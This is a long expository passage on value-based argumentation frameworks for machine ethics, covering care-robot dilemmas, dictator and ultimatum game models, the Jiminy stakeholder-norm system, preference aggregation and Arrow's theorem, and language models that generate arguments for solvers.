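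Ranking whole values creates a problem for McKinlay and colleagues that weights avoid. Their sprinkler system ranks a watered garden above saving water. When it rains, the garden gets wet either way, so the system should save water. But if the ranking still applied, the argument for a watered garden would support both options and still defeat the argument for saving water, so the system could justify running the sprinkler in the rain. McKinlay and colleagues therefore drop the ranking when it rains. With weights, the equal benefits to the garden would cancel out and the sprinkler would stay off.

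### Weighing the facts but not the principles

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, try to use numbers without ranking the principles. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. Acting for the patient's good supports giving the medicine, and respect for autonomy supports not giving it. Baldi and colleagues attach weights only to the facts, 7 for the risk to the patient and 9 for the strength of the refusal.

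An argument is as strong as its weakest weighted fact, so giving the medicine weighs 7 and withholding it weighs 9. The user can also set a budget for inconsistency, which lets the system ignore attacks up to that weight. Only the largest ignored attack counts against the budget, so a budget of 7 covers ten attacks of weight 7 as well as one. With a budget of 0, the system returns two positions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, it can also accept both principles together. It then slightly favours withholding the medicine, though a human operator can override it.

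However, comparing 7 with 9 gives the two principles equal weight, because it treats one point of risk as equal to one point of reluctance. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of risk. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient who scores 90% for severity and 80% for reduced mental capacity. Earlier in the paper, they report that the risk assessment system they build on rates a patient with those scores at 95%. With that figure, giving the medicine would weigh 9.5 against 9, which would reverse the recommendation.

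The numbers in the care home depend on a similar choice. If 1 on the health scale means saving a life, an examination after a stumble might be worth 0.01. If 1 means the most that such an examination usually achieves, it might be worth 0.2. The loss of privacy is still 0.9, so the weight on health at which the robot should tell the daughter drops from 90 to 4.5, although the stumble and its consequences are the same. The home therefore cannot choose a weight until it has decided what the top of each scale means, and that decision may be a moral choice too.

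## Can the method explain how people share money?

Experiments on sharing money allow a partial check of the method, because economists have recorded what people did when their own gain conflicted with someone else's. There is no record of right answers for checking a care home's ranking or weights. If people choose by ranking values, a short ranked list of values should reproduce the choices in the experiments.

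### What people do with the money

In the dictator game, one player receives a small sum, usually $5 or $10, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A dictator who wanted only money would give nothing, but *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) reports that about 70% of dictators typically give something. When Forsythe and colleagues (1994) had dictators divide $10, 79% gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

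In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse the proposer's offer, and then neither player gets anything. If both wanted only money, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer the smallest one possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen's meta-analysis of 37 papers, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

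Most early subjects in ultimatum game experiments were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, with a day or two's wages at stake. Mean offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

| Group | Mean offer | Most common offers | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
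| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15%, 25% | Families work almost entirely on their own |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 20% | Hunters share meat, often reluctantly |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 50%, 30%, 25% | Families work almost entirely on their own |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 50%, 40% | Hunters leave their catch for the camp to share |
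| Lamelara, Indonesia | 58% | 50% | Crews of a dozen or more hunt whales |

Responses varied as much as offers. The Machiguenga rejected one of 21 offers, although more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30%. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers at or below 20%. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as unfairly low ones.

### Five ways to divide 100

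Atkinson and Bench-Capon model a dictator who can keep 100, 70, 50, 30 or nothing. They use five values: the dictator's own money, the other player's money, giving, image and equality. Any gift promotes giving, and keeping everything demotes image because it looks mean. An even split promotes equality.

For the two money values, more is always better, so "you could keep more" is an objection to any gift. But a small gift serves the value of giving as well as a large one.

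The dictator's choice then depends on the ranking:

- Dictators who put their own money first keep 100.
- Those who put giving or image above their own money, and their own money above equality and the other's money, keep 70.
- Those who put equality above their own money, and their own money above the other's, keep 50.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that people prefer money for themselves to money for the other player, and note that almost all real people in the dictator's role make one of these three choices.

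A VAF alone cannot explain the second result. If giving is the highest-ranked value, the arguments for the four splits that include a gift all attack each other, and every attack succeeds because the arguments share that value. This creates a tie, like the one between speed cameras and education. Atkinson and Bench-Capon break it according to which player's money the dictator values more.

The model also matches the $3 gifts only because it allows no gift smaller than 30. If dictators can divide $10 in whole dollars, those who rank giving first and their own money second should give $1, since that serves giving as well as $3 does and leaves them more money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite experiments in which dictators gave trivial amounts, but the most common gift in Forsythe's study was $3.

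The model cannot distinguish people who enjoy giving from people who fear looking mean, because both rankings of values lead to a 70/30 split. Some experimenters have made the choice anonymous to separate these motives. This may not work, since some dictators may not want to look mean to themselves.

### When the other player starts with the money

Atkinson and Bench-Capon think their approach explains framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented differently, better than utility theory does. The economist Nicholas Bardsley found that dictators' generosity could reverse if they were also able to take the other player's money. A utility that depends only on how the money is finally divided cannot explain this, because those divisions are the same. In an AATS+V, the same division can promote different values depending on where the players started.

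Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare three starting points: neither player has anything, the dictator has 100, or the other player has 100. The table shows what follows from their marks if any move towards equality is good enough and the next value breaks ties. The first number in each pair is the dictator's share.

| Dictator's ranking | Both start with 0 | Dictator starts with 100 | Other starts with 100 |
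|---|---|---|---|
| Own money first | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Giving, then own money | 70/30 | 70/30 | 100/0 |
| Image, then own money | 70/30 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Equality, then own money | 50/50 | 70/30 | 70/30 |

The second row reproduces the reversal. A dictator who starts with nothing gives 30 for the pleasure of giving. If the other player already has the 100, leaving some of it is not a gift, so the same ranking leads the dictator to take it all.

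But the modeller has to decide where the game starts. Subjects arrive with no money, which suggests the first column, yet they may feel that the $10 is theirs once the experimenter hands it over, which suggests the second. A dictator who puts equality first gives 50 in one case and 30 in the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that framing might also change the ranking, for example by making an unequal start look unfair and so making equality more important. If both the starting point and the ranking can change, the method can fit almost any framing effect.

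Utility theory can also take the starting point into account. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, measures gains and losses from a reference point. Suppose a dictator's utility is the money they keep, plus a bonus of 40 if the other player ends up with more than they started with. When both start with nothing, keeping everything is worth 100, and giving 30 is worth 70 + 40 = 110. When the other player starts with the 100, the dictator cannot earn the bonus, so taking everything is best. Adding this one bonus is enough to reproduce the second row of the table.

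Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that a utility function applied to steps might account for the behaviour. They object that it would become complicated if some values had to count as satisfied by any amount, but the flat bonus handles this easily. Their stronger objections are that people are bad at putting numbers on what they care about, and that "I enjoy giving" explains a choice better than a formula. Eight years later, however, they assigned numbers to the values to model the ultimatum game.

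### Why refuse free money?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the values for that model from earlier work with McBurney. The values are each player's money, each player's contentment, the proposer's generosity, and equality. Each state records how much money the players have and whether they are content. The proposer can make a very high offer (more than half), an equal one, a fair one (40% to 50%) or a low one (less than 40%). The responder then accepts or rejects the offer, which gives eight joint actions.

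| Offer | If the responder accepts | If the responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Both players' money +, generosity +, responder's contentment +, equality – | Generosity +, proposer's money – |
| Equal | Both players' money +, generosity +, responder's contentment + | Generosity +, proposer's money – |
| Fair | Both players' money +, equality – | Proposer's money – |
| Low | Both players' money +, proposer's contentment +, equality –, responder's contentment – | Proposer's money –, proposer's contentment – |

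A responder might care only about their own money, their own contentment and equality. The money is a reason to accept a low offer, but they would also have reasons to refuse it, because they would resent the deal and it would be unequal. They accept only if they rank money above the other two values. The same reasoning applies to the other offers.

| Responder's ranking | Offers they reject |
|---|---|
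| Money first | None |
| Contentment, money, equality | Low |
| Contentment, equality, money | Low and fair |
| Equality first | Everything except an equal split |

Under these rankings, no responder rejects an equal split, and anyone who rejects a very high offer should also reject low and fair ones. The Au and Gnau did reject both low and very high offers, as people who put equality first would. But Henrich and colleagues attribute these refusals to gift-giving customs. In these societies, accepting even an unsolicited gift commits the receiver to repay it at a time the giver chooses, and a large gift makes the receiver the giver's subordinate.

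The model therefore predicts the refusal correctly but gives the wrong reason for it, which matters because the method is meant to show people's reasons. A modeller could add independence as a value that very large gifts demote. That would fit the anthropologists' account, but it would also allow a responder to reject very high offers and accept fair ones, so the model would rule out fewer patterns of behaviour.

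### Whalers, traders and families on their own

Henrich and colleagues found that a society's offers could be predicted from how much its people gained by working together and how much they relied on markets. Together these two factors explained 68% of the variation in mean offers between groups. Sex, age and relative wealth did not explain individual offers.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these features into three profiles. They weight the values and look for an offer that has the highest expected utility whatever the chance of acceptance.

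| Way of life | Weights | Best offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Generosity 1, own money 0.3 | Equal |
| Commercial exchange | Responder's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | Equal |
| Neither | Own money 1 | Low |

The profiles fit the two ends of Henrich's range fairly well. The Machiguenga, who cooperate little outside the family, offered 26%. The Lamelara whalers offered 58% on average, which the model would class as very high, but 63% of them offered exactly half. The Tsimane fit less well. They cooperate as little as the Machiguenga, and their mean of 37% counts as low, but half was one of their most common offers. The Hadza share meat extensively, yet in small camps they offered 27%, far below the equal split in the cooperative profile.

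Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the results preliminary. They did not build a profile for each society or model its responders. The profiles also add little to Henrich's statistics, because they translate his two predictors, cooperation and trade, into two values, generosity and the other player's contentment. The best offer also depends on the weights. In their calculations, it falls from "equal" to "fair" if the commercial proposer's own money counts 1 instead of 0.3 and the responder's money counts 0.3.

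A more basic problem with reading values from offers is that a completely selfish proposer might offer half, just like a generous one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's test compares offers at the same chance of acceptance, but real responders refuse low offers more often. In industrial societies, they reject offers below 20% about half the time, so a proposer who offers just under 20 out of 100 earns about 40 on average, whereas one who offers half earns 50 if everyone accepts. Selfishness explains students' offers, which generally come close to maximising their income, better than offers in the small-scale societies, where most groups offered more than the income-maximising amount.

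Even a low offer isn't necessarily selfish. In an Evonomics essay, Henrich argues that these games measure how people treat strangers in cash dealings and have little to do with generosity to family or loyalty to friends. Someone who offers a stranger 15% may be keeping the rest for their relatives, but the model would record this as a preference for the proposer's own money.

### How much could the model get wrong?

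Six values have 720 strict rankings, but many of these lead to the same behaviour, so the model has less freedom to fit the data than that number suggests. The responder's three values, for example, have six rankings, which produce only four patterns of refusal. The important question is whether any possible result would contradict the model.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's weighted model of the proposer fails this test. They list weights that make each of the four offers the best one, so the model can fit whichever offer a society prefers. The modeller can also add values, such as independence. Other formalisms can match people's choices too. *Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming* (2020) uses a different kind of argumentation to reproduce survey answers about the dictator game.

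A better test would measure people's values first and then predict their choices. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest using a questionnaire for this. Such a test could show, for instance, whether people who say equality matters most refuse unequal offers that favour them.

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) compares several kinds of simulated agent with human data in more detail, using 5,950 demands and replies collected from five studies of the ultimatum game. Its value-based agents weigh wealth and fairness. A proposer demands the share with the highest utility, and a responder accepts if accepting has higher utility than rejecting, which counts as completely fair but brings no money.

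In single-round games, the best version of each kind of agent gave these averages. For the norm followers, this is the version that starts with random behaviour.

| | Share the proposer demanded | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.2% | 81% |
| Agents who learn to maximise money | 55.1% | 60% |
| Agents who follow perceived norms | 49.4% | 50% |
| Value-based agents | 56.1% | 82% |

The value-based agents match both averages closely, but Mercuur and colleagues tuned them to do so. They searched about 80,000 combinations of two settings, the average and the spread of how much more agents care about wealth than fairness, and kept the combination closest to the human data. Two adjustable settings can often reproduce two averages. The comparison could still fail, as it did for the norm followers, which did not match people's acceptance rate with any starting behaviour that they tried.

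These agents also weigh their values instead of ranking them. If everyone ranked wealth and fairness, proposers would demand either half or nearly everything. A mixture of these two groups could demand 56% on average, but Mercuur and colleagues treat human demands as normally distributed, with most near the average, so people seem to trade wealth off against fairness.

When the game is repeated over ten rounds, people's demands rise slightly, and their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. The value-based agents don't reproduce these changes because their weights are fixed, so their behaviour stays the same. The norm followers do learn. Responders accept demands up to the average they have seen, and proposers aim midway between the lowest rejected demand and the highest accepted one. A group of 32 with about ten norm followers stays within the range of human behaviour in most rounds, but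 it does not reproduce the later recovery in acceptance. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour steady while norms let it change, sometimes away from what people do.

### From what people do to what an agent should do

A model that fits people's behaviour is useful to an agent that has to deal with them. A care-home robot negotiating a price for a resident would need to know that people often refuse an insulting offer even when they would gain by accepting it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that even if game theory correctly described how people should behave, an agent could not expect them to behave that way.

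A ranking can fit how people behave without being morally right. The ranking that puts giving first explains why someone might share 30 in one version of the dictator game and take everything in another. An agent designed to follow it would give from a shared pot but take all of a stranger's money. Many people would think taking someone's money is worse than failing to give them any, and would want to correct the agent's switch from giving to taking.

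A designer also cannot recover a ranking from behaviour alone. Of the 120 rankings of the five values in the dictator game, sixteen lead to a 70/30 split when both players start with nothing. In some of these, giving ranks above the dictator's own money, while in others only image ranks above it. An agent with the first kind of ranking would share even when alone, but one with the second kind might keep everything, and tests in which someone always watched would not reveal the difference.

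## How can one machine answer to several stakeholders?

Even if a designer could find out how each person ranks the values, a care-home robot would still answer to several parties. The resident, her daughter, the home, the robot's maker and the law may each have their own rules. A VAF evaluates arguments for one audience at a time, so someone has to choose an audience or combine several into one.

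In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a component that combines the stakeholders' norms. Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance, because nobody can consult the manufacturer or a legislator in the middle of an incident. Stakeholders don't have to explain the values or moral theory behind their norms. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and a fixed order in which, say, the law always prevails over the user.

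### How norms become arguments

Jiminy uses three kinds of norm. Regulative norms create obligations, and permissive norms create exceptions to them. Constitutive norms define what counts as what, for example that a signed document stating its terms counts as a contract. The program builds arguments by applying these norms to the facts. As in a VAF, an argument from an observed fact outranks any argument about what ought to happen. Permissions outrank obligations, and obligations start out equal in rank.

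In the paper's main example, a smart speaker has recorded evidence of a grave danger to society. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer, and their norms produce five arguments.

| Argument | Stakeholder | Norm behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply: obey the law | Law | A manufacturer's devices should comply with the law |
| Privacy: protect the user's privacy | User | Devices that collect user data should protect privacy |
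| Report: tell the authorities | User | Devices that find a grave danger should report it |
| Collect: gather data without permission | Manufacturer | Devices that find a grave danger should gather data without asking |
| Business: the manufacturer does business in Norway | Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

A second norm in the law requires anyone doing business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. It produces no argument yet, because none of the law's own norms establishes that the manufacturer does business there.

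Liao and colleagues also list which conclusions conflict. Privacy and Comply attack each other, as do Privacy and Collect. Privacy also attacks Report, and Collect attacks Comply, but these two attacks are one-way. The user's norms alone therefore lead to Privacy. The law supports Comply and the manufacturer supports Collect, so every pair of stakeholders disagrees.

### Three steps for a dilemma

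Jiminy first puts all the arguments into one graph and adds the attacks between different stakeholders' arguments. If the arguments still support conflicting obligations, it pools the norms, which adds arguments in which one stakeholder's norm supplies a premise for another's. If the dilemma remains, it removes or reverses attacks using context rules about whose view prevails.

| Step | Change in the example | Preferred extensions (all also contain Business) |
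|---|---|---|
| Compare arguments | Attacks link the three stakeholders | {Collect, Report} or {Privacy} |
| Combine norms | A new argument, GDPR, and Collect attack each other | {Comply, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report} or {Privacy, GDPR} |
| Apply context rules | The law's arguments prevail | {Comply, Report, GDPR} |

The first step reduces three positions to two, but to do so it discards Comply, the law's only argument. Only Privacy can defend Comply against Collect, and Privacy also attacks Comply. A speaker that stopped here would still have to choose between the two remaining positions.

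In the second step, the manufacturer's norm about registration supplies the missing premise for the law's norm about the GDPR. The resulting argument defends Comply against Collect. This makes Comply acceptable again, so there are now three positions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the norms makes this dilemma worse.

They also give a variant in which pooling helps. They replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. This permission defeats both Privacy and Collect, which leaves Comply and Report. It is odd that a permission to ignore privacy defeats the argument for gathering data without consent. If it defeated only Privacy, the speaker would gather the data and report the danger.

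The third step uses three context rules. The law prevails over the manufacturer if the device collects data, and over the user if the device finds a danger. If there is no danger, the user prevails over the law. The first two rules apply here. They remove the attacks from Privacy on Comply and from Collect on GDPR, and reverse the attack from Collect on Comply. Comply is then undefeated and defeats Privacy and Collect, so the speaker reports the danger. If it had found no danger, Report and Collect would not have arisen, and the speaker would have protected the user's privacy.

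The speaker can trace this decision through the graph, but the explanation is strange. The speaker reports the danger because Privacy was the only objection to reporting and Comply defeated Privacy. The seriousness of the danger matters only because it triggers the rule that favours the law. The speaker also follows a data protection law while rejecting the argument for protecting privacy, because legal compliance and privacy are listed as opposites.

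### Ranking parties or ranking values

A VAF can reach the same decision by ranking values. Suppose Comply and GDPR serve legality, Report and Collect serve security, and Privacy serves privacy. An audience that ranks legality first, security second and privacy third accepts Comply, GDPR and Report. This ranking can also explain the report more directly, because security ranks above privacy.

The two methods give different results if the law has no GDPR norm. Jiminy still rejects Collect, because the context rule reverses Collect's attack on Comply. A VAF only deletes that attack, so the audience accepts both Comply and Collect. The speaker then gathers data without permission, even though the audience also accepts that it should obey the law.

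A ranking of parties can also give a care home resident the final say on her own privacy, whereas a VAF with a single value of privacy cannot distinguish her appeals to it from the home's. But a ranking of parties does not account for the reasons behind an argument. If the law ranks above the manufacturer, a minor regulation defeats the manufacturer's argument for keeping users safe as easily as it would defeat an argument for profit.

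An earlier design, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), ranks values. Its example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where that is illegal. The law's norms support calling the police, while the parents' and manufacturer's norms oppose it, which gives two preferred extensions. The system then compares the sets of values behind them, in an ordering that puts legality first and health last. It calls the police if it compares the best values in each set, but the sets tie if it compares the worst, because both include health. The design assumes someone has supplied the ordering, but the 2023 version avoids a fixed ordering because the stakeholders may never agree on one.

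### Merging several rankings into one

Suppose the people in the care home do rank their values, and the home wants a single ranking for the robot.

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Privacy | Health | Cost |
| Manager | Cost | Privacy | Health |
| Daughter | Health | Cost | Privacy |

Majority voting can fail to rank the values, even though it seems fair and each person's ranking is consistent. The resident and the manager rank privacy above health, the resident and the daughter rank health above cost, and the manager and the daughter rank cost above privacy. These preferences form a majority cycle, so they cannot be combined into a ranking.

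After a resident falls, the robot could leave her alone (privacy), send for a doctor (health) or watch her through a camera, which needs no extra staff (cost). The arguments for these actions attack one another. If a majority of the three stakeholders decides which attacks succeed, the privacy argument can defeat the health argument, which defeats the cost argument, which defeats the privacy argument. The only preferred extension is then empty, so no action is accepted, even though each stakeholder's own ranking of the values would select one.

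Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, show that requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. For any required share of the votes, they construct a longer circle of attacks, with more parties and values, in which the vote produces a pattern that no ranking of the values can explain.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. Two conditions seem reasonable for any rule that merges rankings:

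- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one value above another, so does the merged ranking.
- Independence: the merged order of two values depends only on how people order those two.

Suppose a rule must combine any set of individual rankings of at least three values into one complete ranking. Suppose it must also meet two conditions. If everyone ranks one value above another, the rule must do the same, and its ranking of any two values must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow's theorem states that the only such rules are dictatorships, which always copy the same person's ranking. Majority voting on each pair of values meets both conditions but does not always produce a ranking. With only two values and an odd number of voters, it always does.

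Another option is to give up independence, as the Borda rule does. Each person gives a value one point for every value they rank below it. In the care home, all three values score 3, so whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule decides the outcome.

Even a clear Borda result can depend on a preference that seems irrelevant. In Lisowski and colleagues' main example, three experts consider banning diesel cars from a city to help the environment. One objection, based on social fairness, is that tradespeople cannot afford new vehicles. Another, based on infrastructure, is that electric cars need too many new charging stations. The city could answer both by spending money, but the economy ranks first overall, so the argument against extra spending defeats those answers.

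The economy scores 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. Fairness ranks above the environment, so the objection about tradespeople defeats the ban. If the second expert swaps the two values at the bottom of her list, fairness and infrastructure, she still judges every attack as before, because no argument for one attacks an argument for the other. But fairness drops to 4 points and ties with the environment, the paper's tie-breaking rule favours the environment, and the ban goes through. Nobody has changed their mind about whether fairness matters more than the environment. The second expert's own ranking supports the ban, so she could get it through by misreporting preferences that don't affect her own conclusions.

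### Do the parties disagree only about rankings?

Merging rankings helps only if the parties' disagreement comes from their rankings. *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) examines when several people's views could come from one VAF seen by different audiences. Airiau and colleagues start with the attacks each person accepts, then look for a shared set of attacks, a shared assignment of values to arguments, and a ranking for each person that would together produce those views.

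If there is no limit on the number of values, a program can quickly check whether people's disagreements over which attacks to accept could come from ranking the same values differently. It collects every attack that anyone accepts, gives each argument its own value and tests whether each person's choices fit some ranking of those values. Someone who ignores A's attack on B and B's attack on C must rank C's value above A's, so they cannot accept an attack from A on C. Nor can anyone ignore every attack in a circle of attacks that others accept, because a ranking cannot be circular.

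Passing this test is weak evidence that people disagree only about values, because the test lets every argument have its own value. An explanation that used few values would be convincing, but it is harder to check whether one exists. Airiau and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when the limit is three or more values and people may know of different arguments. It is easy again if there are at most two values and everyone considers the same arguments.

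If the test fails, the home should ask what else the parties disagree about. The daughter may think a shut door makes a fall more dangerous, and the resident may think it makes no difference. Averaging their rankings of health and privacy would not settle that disagreement.

### Letting models negotiate

Jiminy and a VAF both accept or reject the parties' arguments as they stand. People often settle a conflict by changing the proposal, for instance by telling the daughter that her mother is safe and has asked for some privacy. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) lets a system modify conflicting norms as well as remove them. Language models can also propose new compromises.

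*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) describes training an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, to negotiate between opposing aims. Two copies of the model received aims such as cutting costs and maximising quality, then discussed an invented dilemma for up to seven turns. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and scored each agreed plan from 0 to 5 on how well it expanded people's and agents' ability to act. Failed negotiations scored zero.

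During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. When GPT-5.2 judged which final answer better resolved the conflict, it chose the trained model's over the original's in 63% of its consistent judgements. A model trained towards the same goal without negotiation was chosen over the original in only 42%.

However, the copies already agreed nine times out of ten before training, which suggests that their opposing aims did not constrain them much. They were also instructed to take the other side's aim into account. Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and no humans judged the results.

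One example shows how a compromise can avoid the hard choice. A client tells a therapist that they committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy of the model defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily. This satisfies both sides if the client agrees, but it does not cover what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is when the dilemma matters most.

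Models may also represent their assigned values poorly. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), simulated people with value profiles from an international survey rarely changed position between their first conversations and later ones (only 1.9% did with GPT-4o, on the strict measure). But the models struggled to preserve moderate profiles and often shifted them towards traditional values and a concern with survival. A simulated group could therefore misrepresent the real one even if its members seemed stable. *Model vs. User* (2026) finds that the effects of steering a model towards particular values often fade or reverse during a conversation, although some methods held up under pressure.

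Norms written down in advance, as in Jiminy, do not drift in this way. An agreement between two models playing the resident and her daughter does not mean either woman has agreed to it.

### Who chooses the parties and the rules?

In the smart-speaker example, visitors whose conversations the speaker records have no norms of their own, and neither does the person it reports. Liao and colleagues recognise that broad groups such as users can be divided further, for example into owners and people who lease a device, but their method does not determine whom to include.

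The effect of adding a party depends on the method. If the care home counted its owner as a fourth party with the same ranking as the manager, cost would come first in the Borda count with 5 points, against 4 for privacy and 3 for health. Under Jiminy, a second party with identical norms adds no weight, because the number of arguments on a side does not matter. But a new party with one conflicting norm can create a dilemma, which may leave the decision to the context rules.

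Liao and colleagues assume that the rules for which stakeholder prevails are given and that their source depends on the field. But a rule such as "the law prevails over the user if there is a danger" largely settles how far privacy should yield to security. In a care home, "the family prevails over the resident after a blow to the head" would settle the conflict between health and privacy in those cases. Such a rule would probably differ depending on whether the manufacturer wrote it or the home agreed on it with residents.

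The design includes some safeguards. Each party's norms are public, so others can criticise them. Designers can also have Jiminy stop at the first step that resolves the dilemma, so context rules apply only when the parties' own norms do not resolve it.

Jiminy also works out what a situation counts as before it applies any priorities. Otherwise, if emergencies gave the daughter priority, she could call every fall an emergency and use that priority to defeat her mother's objection that it was not one. If the two women's norms about whether a fall is an emergency attack each other equally, however, the dilemma remains. Liao and colleagues suggest that the machine could then choose for itself, but they leave open what it should do.

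The Jiminy paper compares its stakeholders to countries in international law, which have no fixed ranking. But each country has its own rules about whose law applies to a cross-border dispute, whereas Jiminy has a single set of context rules. The resident and her daughter can argue through Jiminy about what the robot should do, but they cannot supply competing rules about whose view should prevail.

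## Can language models supply the arguments?

Jiminy uses norms that each party wrote in advance, and an AATS+V needs a hand-built map of states and actions. A language model could save much of this work, because it can read a care home's night log and write reasons for and against telling a resident's daughter about a fall. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, recommend that the model generate the arguments and the attacks between them, and that a separate program, the solver, compute which arguments stand. For a VAF, the model would also label each argument with a value, and the home would rank the values.

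People can then correct the arguments and see the resulting conclusion. In Vasileiou and colleagues' example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A doctor adds that the drug is unsafe for this patient, and the solver recomputes the result, which may reverse the recommendation. The doctor could raise the same objection with an ordinary chatbot, but would have no guarantee of how it would affect the answer.

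### One fall, stage by stage

Suppose the log shows that the resident fell at 2.10, got up and asked the robot not to tell her daughter. At 2.25 a nurse examined her and took charge of her care. The home ranks health first, then privacy, then convenience.

1. The model reads the log and writes three arguments, Tell, Silence and Nurse.
2. It lists the attacks. Tell and Silence attack each other, and Nurse attacks Tell.
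3. It labels Tell with health, Silence with privacy and Nurse with fact.
4. The solver deletes Silence's attack on Tell, accepts Nurse, removes Tell and accepts Silence. The robot says nothing to the daughter.

The solver always gives the same answer for the same input, but it doesn't check the model's list. The table shows what the robot does after a single mistake in the first three stages, in this home and in one that ranks privacy above health.

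| The model's mistake | Health first | Privacy first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Leaves out Nurse | Tells | Stays silent |
| Invents a fact that defeats Nurse | Tells | Stays silent |
| Makes Nurse attack Silence instead of Tell | Tells | Tells |
| Labels Nurse "convenience" | Tells | Stays silent |
| Labels Nurse "health" | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Leaving out one argument can reverse the verdict, as it did for Hal and Carla, and the remaining graph gives no sign that an argument is missing. The misdirected attack does the most damage, because Nurse is labeled "fact" and so defeats Silence under any ranking of the values. A model could easily make this mistake if it took "the staff already know" as a reason that secrecy no longer matters. The last mistake is harmless because an attack succeeds when both arguments have the same value.

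Mistakes can also build up from stage to stage. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study of argumentative essay writing in which models did well on the separate tasks but worse when the researchers chained the tasks together.

Value labels are hard to assign even without an outright mistake. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) uses one model to extract the premises from each speech in a debate and another to score the resulting arguments on Schwartz's ten basic values. An argument can score on several values, so a VAF would need a further rule for choosing one. The model must also work out what a value requires in the situation. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate step, in which a model turns an abstract value into a rule for the case before evaluating the possible actions. They tested open models and found them weakest at abductive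 moral reasoning, which means inferring a plausible reading instead of deducing a conclusion. Deciding what privacy requires of a robot after a fall at night is largely this kind of inference.

### Arguments about facts

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) describe a system of this type, ArgLLM, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. ArgLLM does not use values or audiences. Its arguments can support other arguments as well as attack them, and each has a strength between 0 and 1.

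1. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
2. The model scores how convincing each argument is.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores. Attackers with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on have a joint strength of 1 – (1 – v₁)(1 – v₂)…, and the same goes for supporters. If the supporters are stronger by d, a claim that starts at s rises to s + (1 – s)d. If the attackers are stronger by d, it falls to s – sd.

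A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true. Suppose the claim "the robot should tell the daughter" starts at 0.5. If the model scores the health argument at 0.8 and the privacy argument at 0.6, the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot tells her.

Freedman and colleagues tested the system only on factual claims, 500 each from sets on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exam questions. They ran Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini on all three sets, and GPT-4o on the medical claims only. The table gives the accuracy of the two GPT-4o models, using the better of the two depths for ArgLLM.

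| Claims and model | Plain question | Step-by-step prompt | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 76% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM is about as accurate as step-by-step prompting and easier to explain and contest. This conclusion is fair for the last column, but when the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy usually drops, by nine points for GPT-4o. Much of the system's accuracy therefore comes from the model's direct rating of the claim, which is used as the starting score. For a moral claim, that score would be the model's moral verdict.

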